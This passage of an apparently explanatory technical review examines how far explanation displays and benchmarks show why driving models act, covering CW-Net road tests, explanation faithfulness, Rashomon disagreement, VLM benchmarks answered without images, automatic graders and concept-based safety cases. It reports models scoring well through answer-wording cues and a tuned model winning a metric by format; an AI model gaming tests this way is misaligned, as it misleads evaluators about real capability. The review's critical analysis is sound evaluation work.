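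But according to the preprint, this event used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concepts were computed in parallel with the planner's decision and did not control the car. The concept layer and the planner's scoring step both take the same internal activity as input. If that activity changed when the car moved, both outputs could change without either affecting the other.

Tomov's statement that the concepts directly determine driving behaviour therefore doesn't apply to this event as the preprint describes it. The conclusion on volny.centrum.cz that the explanation led the driver to a property the model used may be true, but it is too strong for the evidence, because moving the car also changed its angle to the road, its distance from the kerb and the trajectories open to it. A better test would have left the car in place and driven one parked vehicle away. If the stop persisted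 with every vehicle more than 3 metres away, closeness would be an unlikely cause.

The explanation was still useful, because the driver got a hypothesis from the display, tried it, and got the car moving. A display can help in this way even if its values only correlate with the decision, but those values may not show what caused it.

### Stopping for a vehicle that was not there

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again.

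Compared with the scene label, the concept value is a false positive. False positives are common at an average precision of 0.23, so the label comparison alone would suggest that the concept layer made a mistake. But the car stopped each time, as it would for a stopped vehicle, so it is more likely that the value correctly showed what the model was responding to, even though it was wrong about the scene. This reading assumes that the reward layer received the high value.

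Removing the cone was a good test of the driver's explanation, because it showed that the car didn't need the cone to stop. It was a weaker test of the explanation on the display, because something else at that spot, such as a road marking or a bend, could have both caused the stop and raised the concept value. To test the concept, an engineer could replay the recorded sensor data with "approaching stopped vehicle" set to zero and check whether the reward layer then scores continuing above stopping.

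Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data. That is plausible if cars in the training recordings often stopped in similar places, but the cone test doesn't establish it. An engineer would need to find those recordings, or retrain the planner without them and see whether the stop disappears.

### The cyclist and the backup brake

The third event is the most serious because the car appeared to behave well. It consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, so the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate backup system had overridden them and braked when the car got too close.

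MIT News says the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says the vehicle was detecting the cyclist properly. The Rundown's more detailed account reconciles the two. The car's perception system detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to take cyclists as input. The cyclist was therefore missing from the planner's internal activity, and the concept layer could only use indirect signs, such as other traffic slowing down.

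The near-zero F1 over the whole holdout set had already shown that the cyclist concept didn't work, but not whether the planner or the concept layer was responsible. The stop on the road couldn't show this either, because it would have looked much the same if the planner had given way to cyclists. The cause became clear only when the investigators compared the planner's chosen trajectory with what the car did and found that the backup system had intervened.

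This comparison is worth making in any road test, because a tester who records only that the car stopped will credit the planner with the backup system's successes. A tester who also logged the planned trajectory would have seen the planner fail the cyclist test every time, with or without a concept display.

The three events look like this when the two kinds of error are kept apart:

| What the display showed | Was it true of the scene? | Was it true of the model? |
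|---|---|---|
| "Close to another vehicle" was high near parked cars | Yes, if one was within 3 metres | Possibly, but in this version the concept did not drive the car |
| "Approaching stopped vehicle" was high near the cone | No | Probably, since the car kept stopping |
| "Close to cyclist" was low beside a cyclist | No | Yes, since the planner received no cyclist input |

The preprint mentions a fourth event but leaves it out of its results. The three reported events therefore show that the display can expose a planner's faults, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

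### Whether a poor score reveals the planner's weakness

Kenny and colleagues argue that when the layer separates a concept poorly, this suggests that the planner doesn't represent the concept well. The argument is reasonable because the planner is frozen, and the cyclist example supports it strongly, since a low label score, a low value on the road and a missing input all pointed to the same fault.

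The objection is that a weak concept classifier can be wrong where the planner is right. The concept layer might miss a cyclist because the planner represents cyclists in a pattern too complex for the layer to detect, because the training data contains too few cyclists, or because the labels are wrong. The display would then show a low value for a cyclist that the planner was about to avoid, and a driver who trusted the display would intervene unnecessarily. A wrongly high value would be worse, because the driver might trust the planner when it was about to hit someone.

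For most of the concepts, the average scores support the objection. The average concept in the table of counts fires in about half of the frames in which its label is 0. If those false alarms matched what the planner detected on the road, it would be reacting to absent things most of the time and could hardly drive competitively. Many of them more likely come from the concept layer, the cut-off or the labels. A poor score is therefore a reason to investigate the planner, but the investigation may well find no fault with it.

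When the concepts do drive the car, the reward layer depends on their values, so if the concept layer misses the cyclist, the wrapped planner can miss the cyclist too. The low value then correctly describes the wrapped planner but not the original, which might have avoided the cyclist. A safety driver in the wrapped car needs this explanation, but an engineer who used it to repair the original would look for a fault that wasn't there. The imitation loss reduces this risk, but a rare concept contributes little to a loss averaged over millions of examples.

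A tester can locate the fault by training the same kind of cyclist classifier at successive points in the system and checking each one on new drives:

| Where a classifier can detect cyclists | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the perception system's output, but not in the planner's input | The planner never receives the cyclists |
| In the planner's input, but not in its internal activity | The planner discards them, or represents them in a form the classifier can't read |
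| In the planner's internal activity, but CW-Net's own cyclist value stays low | The concept layer is at fault |
| Nowhere | The labels are wrong, or there are too few examples |

CW-Net's cyclist belongs in the first row. If the second row applies, it is worth trying a more powerful classifier before concluding that the planner is at fault. To check whether the planner uses its representation of the cyclist, the tester should also delete the cyclist from the planner's input and see whether the chosen trajectory changes.

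### What the explanations helped people predict

The road events are individual cases, with no comparison group of drivers who lacked the display. The preprint also reports a study of 120 people to support its title's claim that explanations improve people's mental models of the car. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* paper has two online studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering and analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks. Those 99 may be the remainder of the preprint's 120 or a new group.

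The explanations improved people's predictions of the vehicle's behaviour, and in the 99-person study the benefit extended to surprising events. Speed and steering are a useful comparison because both help to predict what a car will do next, so an advantage over them suggests that the concepts add information beyond the car's current motion.

The Rundown notes that a person was driving when the team made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, so concept values computed from those recordings can't have caused the car's movements. If participants predicted what the car did next, they were predicting a human driver's behavior, and the result would show that the concepts are informative about traffic situations. If they predicted the trajectory the planner would have chosen, the result would be more direct evidence about the planner. Neither version tests whether a safety driver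 could use the display in time to prevent a collision.

Better predictions of the car's behaviour also don't show that the concepts are named correctly. Suppose a unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" rises before nearly every stop, whatever the reason for the stop. People would soon learn to expect a stop when the value rises, so their predictions would improve even if there was never a stopped vehicle. A study could check this by showing one group the same values with the names swapped. If that group predicted the car's behaviour equally well, the benefit would come from the values alone.

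According to The Rundown's summary of the project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept that the team tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A driver watching the road has little time to do this. The cyclist event unfolded over repeated approaches, with a working backup brake.

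## What a benchmark score leaves unproven

A high score shows that the model's concepts agree with the labels on scenes like those in the test, provided that the labels are accurate, each drive is in only one set, and the cut-offs come from validation data. Developers often want to claim more, for example that the car acts for the reasons it reports or that it is safe.

### A person's reason and the model's reason

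The labels in datasets such as BDD-OIA and BDD-X record what an observer thought mattered. A benchmark built on them measures an explanation's plausibility, meaning how well it fits what people would say. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model, or faithful without being plausible.

In an invented example, a dataset contains 100 recorded stops, each with a red light and a stopped car ahead. Annotators gave the light as the reason for 80 stops and the car for 20, but the planner under test responds only to the car. An explanation that always gives the planner's true cause, "stopped car ahead", would match the annotations in 20 stops, while one that always gives "red light" would match in 80 despite being wrong about the planner every time. Training the explanations to score higher on this benchmark would therefore make them less faithful to the planner.

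Heatmaps of the image don't necessarily show what caused the model's decision. Hosseini Azad and colleagues present heatmaps as evidence that their model attends to the regions its reasons name, but they compute each map from an equal mix of the action and reason outputs. A traffic light can therefore stand out on the map because it led the model to output "traffic light" as a reason, even if it had no effect on the decision to stop.

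A test of faithfulness must compare a model's explanation with its behaviour. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes such a test. A vision-language model receives a multiple-choice question about a driving scene, along with two sets of camera images. It answers, then states which option it would choose from each set alone. Asking the question again with only one set shows whether its prediction for that set was correct. The test doesn't need a reason supplied by a human, so a model gets credit for correctly reporting what its answer depends on, even if that dependence is strange. But the test only covers whole images, so a model could be right about which camera mattered but wrong about which object did. Removing a single pedestrian from the scene, as in the editing study described earlier, tests whether the model depends on that pedestrian.

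### Equally good models, different explanations

A faithful explanation describes one trained model. If a developer retrains the model from a different random start, the new version may drive equally well for other reasons. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Rashomon in the Streets*, using 2,131 nuScenes scenes in which DriveLM's annotators had marked relevant objects. They described each scene with Belmecheri and colleagues' qualitative graphs and asked which object had caused the car's action.

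They built two kinds of explainer. The first follows the 2024 method of Belmecheri and colleagues, using decision trees to score the car's relations to one other object at a time. The object with the highest score for the observed action is the explanation. The second is a neural network that predicts the action from the whole graph. A separate attribution method then estimates how much each object contributed to the network's output for the observed action.

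Spieker and colleagues trained 100 tree models, which all performed within 2% of each other, and 116 networks, of which they kept the 32 within 5% of the best. For each scene, they ranked the 42 or 45 input features, such as distance class and relative motion, by importance to each model. They used the DriveLM labels to select the predictions that identified a labelled object. The study therefore measures whether models rely on similar features. Two models could both pick the right pedestrian, one based on distance and the other on direction of movement.

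The main measure was Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models rank the features identically:

| Explainer | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on pairs | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Neural network on the whole graph | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Random rankings from 32 models would give a W of about 0.03. At 0.07, the average correlation between two networks' rankings is only about 0.04, so these networks hardly agree on which features matter, even though they perform about equally well. The 0.14 is harder to interpret because it probably comes from fewer models per scene, and W rises as the number of models falls. If only one network is right about a scene, W is automatically 1, which may explain the maximum of 1.00 that Spieker and colleagues read as perfect agreement.

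They also used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether the models share the same few top features, and found values of 0.6 to 0.9, which they call reassuring. This may be too generous, because they describe chance agreement as following a uniform distribution, which would set it at one half for two categories (important or not). If two models each have one top feature out of 42, and those features differ, the models still agree that the other 40 are not top features. Kappa is then 0.90, even though the models have no top feature in common.

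The explanations may still be faithful, since each may describe its own model correctly. Spieker and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models found different valid reasons or accidental patterns in the data. For example, a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the street are both good reasons to stop. The researchers suggest using human relevance labels during training to make explanations more stable, but acknowledge that the result would then depend on how reliable the labels are. This training would also make the models agree with each other whether or not their decisions depend on the labelled objects.

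### Answering without looking

Many newer benchmarks test a model's understanding of a scene by asking it questions in words. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the answers come from the images. In its benchmark, DriveBench, 12 vision-language models answer the same questions about 200 frames from DriveLM with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a dead camera, and with black images.

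In the original DriveLM questions about the car's own next movement, 78.6% of the answers are "going straight", so a model could score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues chose their frames to balance the answers. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model then answered correctly:

| | Another road user's movement: clean | Black | The car's own behaviour: clean | Black |
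|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| People | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |

GPT-4o answered questions about other road users' movements as well without an image as with one. Xie and colleagues explain that the questions include the camera and the object's position in the picture, from which a model can guess the answer. The results for the car's own behaviour are less informative because GPT-4o did no better than guessing even with clean images, so removing them could hardly lower its score. With about 200 questions in each column, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

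A score that stays the same when images are damaged or blacked out doesn't prove that a model ignores intact images. The model may use intact images but guess without them, and get different questions right each time. Comparing the answers one by one would check this. Xie and colleagues came close to doing so for LLaVA-1.5, which answered "going ahead" under every kind of damage. But the larger Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT lost most of their advantage over guessing on questions about other road users' movements when the images were black, so they had probably been using the intact images.

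These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a later experiment shows that the questions can be flawed too. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the driving company Zoox, used ten-second clips seen from above. Each question asked which manoeuvre a road user was making and offered four options. Gemini 2.5 wrote the correct option from a label and invented three wrong ones. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 38% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

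They then trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on such questions. It scored 93.8% with the video and, on the questions that didn't offer "agent not visible" as an option, still scored 91.9% with the video blanked. It had learned to recognise how Gemini words a correct answer. To remove this cue, Kulgod and colleagues took the wrong options from the correct answers to other clips. Accuracy on the same kind of question without video fell to 27.9%, while the best version with video scored 92.1%. The task can therefore be learned from the video, but the nearly identical score on the original questions didn't show that the model could do without it. The experiment covers only one small model and one task, but it suggests that a tester should run the blank-video test after training as well as before, since the test found a bias of at most 13 points before training and 67 points after.

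Some benchmarks are hard to answer without images. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs each example that has enough visual evidence with one that doesn't, and lets the model abstain. Without images, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of the 2,991 questions that were answerable with them, and it got only 3.31% of the 2,991 right. This is good evidence that the wording doesn't reveal the answers to a model that hasn't been trained on similar questions. The Zoox result is a reason not to assume the same of a model that has.

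### What automatic graders give credit for

Free-text answers need a grader, and DriveBench exposes faults in two common kinds. ROUGE-L scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference. DriveLM-Agent, a model tuned on DriveLM data, led by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, but GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL did better when GPT-3.5 graded the answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that tuning had mostly taught DriveLM-Agent the expected answer format.

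One weakness of GPT-3.5 as a grader is that its scores can depend on how much context it receives. In one example, it gave an answer 86 points out of 100 when it had the marking scheme and the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had both the question and a description of the object.

In two other examples, four models had to identify the important objects in a scene. The first scene has three trucks and an SUV, and the second has a cyclist and a red light ahead. The grader gave the models 60, 60, 58 and 40 points for the first scene, and gave each model the same marks in every category for the second. Of the 60 points, 25 were for clarity and grammar. GPT-4o got 60 for the second scene without mentioning the cyclist. The grader was probably responding more to the style of the answers than to their content, since its marks were the same for two such different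 scenes.

In a third case, GPT-4o got full marks for an answer that had the wrong cause. Xie and colleagues had artificially blurred the images and asked what the car was doing. GPT-4o answered that it was driving fast, which matched the label, and the grader praised the answer's logical use of clues from the surroundings. But Xie and colleagues found that the blur itself tends to make GPT-4o predict fast driving.

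*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) also criticizes some metrics that seem to judge correctness without inspecting the image. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving model, responds by choosing benchmarks with annotations it considers reliable, scored by a language model or by multiple choice. A model could still answer in either format without using the image, so a blank-image score should appear beside the ordinary one.

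### Other roads, rare objects and events over time

The best available test of named concepts on a second dataset is the one by Hosseini Azad and colleagues, who trained on BDD-OIA and also scored their model on nu-AR. They don't state outright that they did no further training on nu-AR, but they describe none. Many reasons are much more common in one dataset than in the other, which distorts F1. Of the twelve common reasons, these five have the most similar shares in the two datasets:

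| Reason | Share of images, BDD-OIA | Share, nu-AR | F1, BDD-OIA | F1, nu-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light (reason to stop) | 23% | 23% | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Traffic light is green | 21% | 18% | 0.537 | 0.403 |
| Obstacle: person | 7% | 7% | 0.509 | 0.610 |
| Obstacles on the left lane | 20% | 15% | 0.588 | 0.525 |
| Obstacles on the right lane | 27% | 21% | 0.649 | 0.507 |

Four of the five got worse, most clearly the traffic light as a reason to stop, which is equally common in both datasets. The pedestrian concept did not get worse and may have improved, although nu-AR has only 108 images with that label. An average would hide this difference. Different people labelled the two datasets, so some of the change may come from the labels. Eight of the nine rarest reasons score zero on nu-AR, where none of the nine has more than 12 images.

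DriveBench gives a rougher comparison. Dolphins, a model tuned on BDD videos, scored 9.6 out of 100 on questions about nuScenes scenes with clean images and 11.0 with black images. Most of the general-purpose models scored above 20. Xie and colleagues call this surprising. The question format was also new to Dolphins, so the unfamiliar roads may not be the main cause of its low scores.

A model can also recognize a concept correctly in a new country but apply the wrong rule to it. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from six countries, without telling them which country they are seeing. A right turn at a red light is usually legal in the United States but prohibited in Japan. On the same type of task, the accuracy of open models varied by tens of points between countries, and giving the models the relevant rule recovered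 much of the loss. Ma and colleagues attribute most errors to missing knowledge of local rules, not to misperception. A bottleneck model with a perfect "red light" unit would fail in the same way if its list had no concept for the country. Each country's scenes come from a different dataset, so the cameras also differ between countries, which weakens the comparison.

Benchmarks of dangerous scenes contain too few ordinary streets, the opposite problem from random driving. *DRAMA-X* (Godbole, Gao and Tu, 2025) uses 5,686 clips selected from the Tokyo dataset DRAMA, and 97% of them contain a risk. That leaves about 170 clips for measuring false alarms. Only 369 of the 9,606 labelled road users are cyclists. The selection also removed people who were too small or poorly visible in the image, so good recall on DRAMA-X is little evidence that a model detects the pedestrians who are hardest to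 see.

Benchmark scores can also miss whether a model understands events over time. DRAMA-X defines "intent" as a road user's immediate movement, calculated by a program from the video. A pedestrian who is waiting to step out is therefore labelled "stationary", though a driver would want to know that they mean to cross. Xie and colleagues removed questions from DriveBench that depended heavily on earlier frames, because models couldn't answer them from a single image. That was fair to the models, but it means that DriveBench mostly doesn't test whether they recognize "yielding" or "about to cross".

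### A safety argument built on concepts

Before a driving system goes on the road, its developer has to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The ISO 26262 standard requires one for functional safety. Learned components are hard to fit into a safety case because their specification is often little more than a set of labelled examples. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a concept bottleneck model to close part of this gap.

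Their example is a highway assistant that returns control to the driver when it sees a roadwork sign. An ordinary classifier can only have requirements such as a minimum recall for that sign. With a bottleneck, the developer can also require a minimum recall for each of the sign's properties: white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol. The argument is a tree. At the top is the claim that the component meets its safety requirements, and below it are goals that each need evidence:

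| Goal | What the concepts add |
|---|---|
| The specification is complete enough | A description of every sign by its colour, shape, numbers and symbols |
| The design is suitable | A layer that a person can inspect |
| Tests show the required performance | A separate recall for each property |
| The system detects failures in use | Rules such as "exactly one shape" and "at most one border colour" |

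Costa de Araujo and colleagues tested the idea on a German dataset of 43 types of traffic sign, described by 43 concepts. They rounded each concept to 0 or 1 before the second network received it, to prevent leakage through graded values. Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck averaged 97.3% accuracy and an ordinary network 99.1%. The count below covers the 12,630 test images of one bottleneck model:

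| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The researchers worry most about the 57 images where the sign was identified correctly but the concepts were wrong, because the explanation can't be trusted there. These are one in six of the images with a concept error. The zero is less impressive than it looks because each type of sign has its own combination of concepts, so the second network only has to learn a lookup table. There is no such table for driving decisions in BDD-OIA, such as "turn left".

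The rules proposed for use on the road are weaker than the argument suggests. The best model missed one roadwork sign, which it classified as a yield sign because it failed to detect the construction symbol. This is the error the assistant must avoid, but the rules don't catch it because the remaining concepts form a valid yield sign. Of the four mistakes the paper illustrates, the rules catch only the one in which the model detected no concepts.

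Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring the severity of a failure by counting the wrong concepts in the image. The missed roadwork sign scores 1, while an ice warning mistaken for "keep right" scores 7. The count helps find badly degraded images, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a failure is.

It is also unclear what the concepts mean, because the researchers assigned concept labels by type of sign. As with the bird photographs labelled by species, a network could output the right list just by recognising the whole sign. The ice warning fits this explanation, because the network output the complete list for another sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts threaten their method and that the concept predictor remains a black box.

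### How far the proposal answers the objections

The proposal answers the first objection, that a person's reason may differ from the model's, well. Its labels describe facts about a sign, so nobody has to guess a motive, and the final classification uses only the rounded concepts. It is still unproven whether each concept has its stated meaning. The developer can test this by covering the symbol or editing the border colour in the image.

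Disagreement between equally good models matters less here too, because a safety case covers one model with fixed weights. The evidence no longer applies once the developer retrains that model. In the 50 runs, average recall over all signs was 95.7%, and the best model reached 97.6%, so one run's result can't be assumed to hold for the next.

Blind answering, where a model answers without using the image, is easy to rule out because the classifier receives no question text to guess from. A black image should also produce no concepts, and an output with no shape would break the rule that every sign has exactly one shape.

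Coverage is the hardest objection to answer. A safety case can limit its claim to stated conditions, such as German motorways, and the developer can add concepts as failures come to light. But Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect difficulty with pedestrians, whose defining features are much harder to list than a sign's. They also don't specify the required recall, which determines how much evidence the developer needs. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, a model must detect about 300 independent cases without a miss. For 99.9%, it needs about 3,000. The 369 cyclists in DRAMA-X would be just enough to show 99% recall if they were all different people and the model missed none of them. Detecting the rider in all 10 nu-AR images that contain one would show only that recall is at least 74%, at the same confidence.
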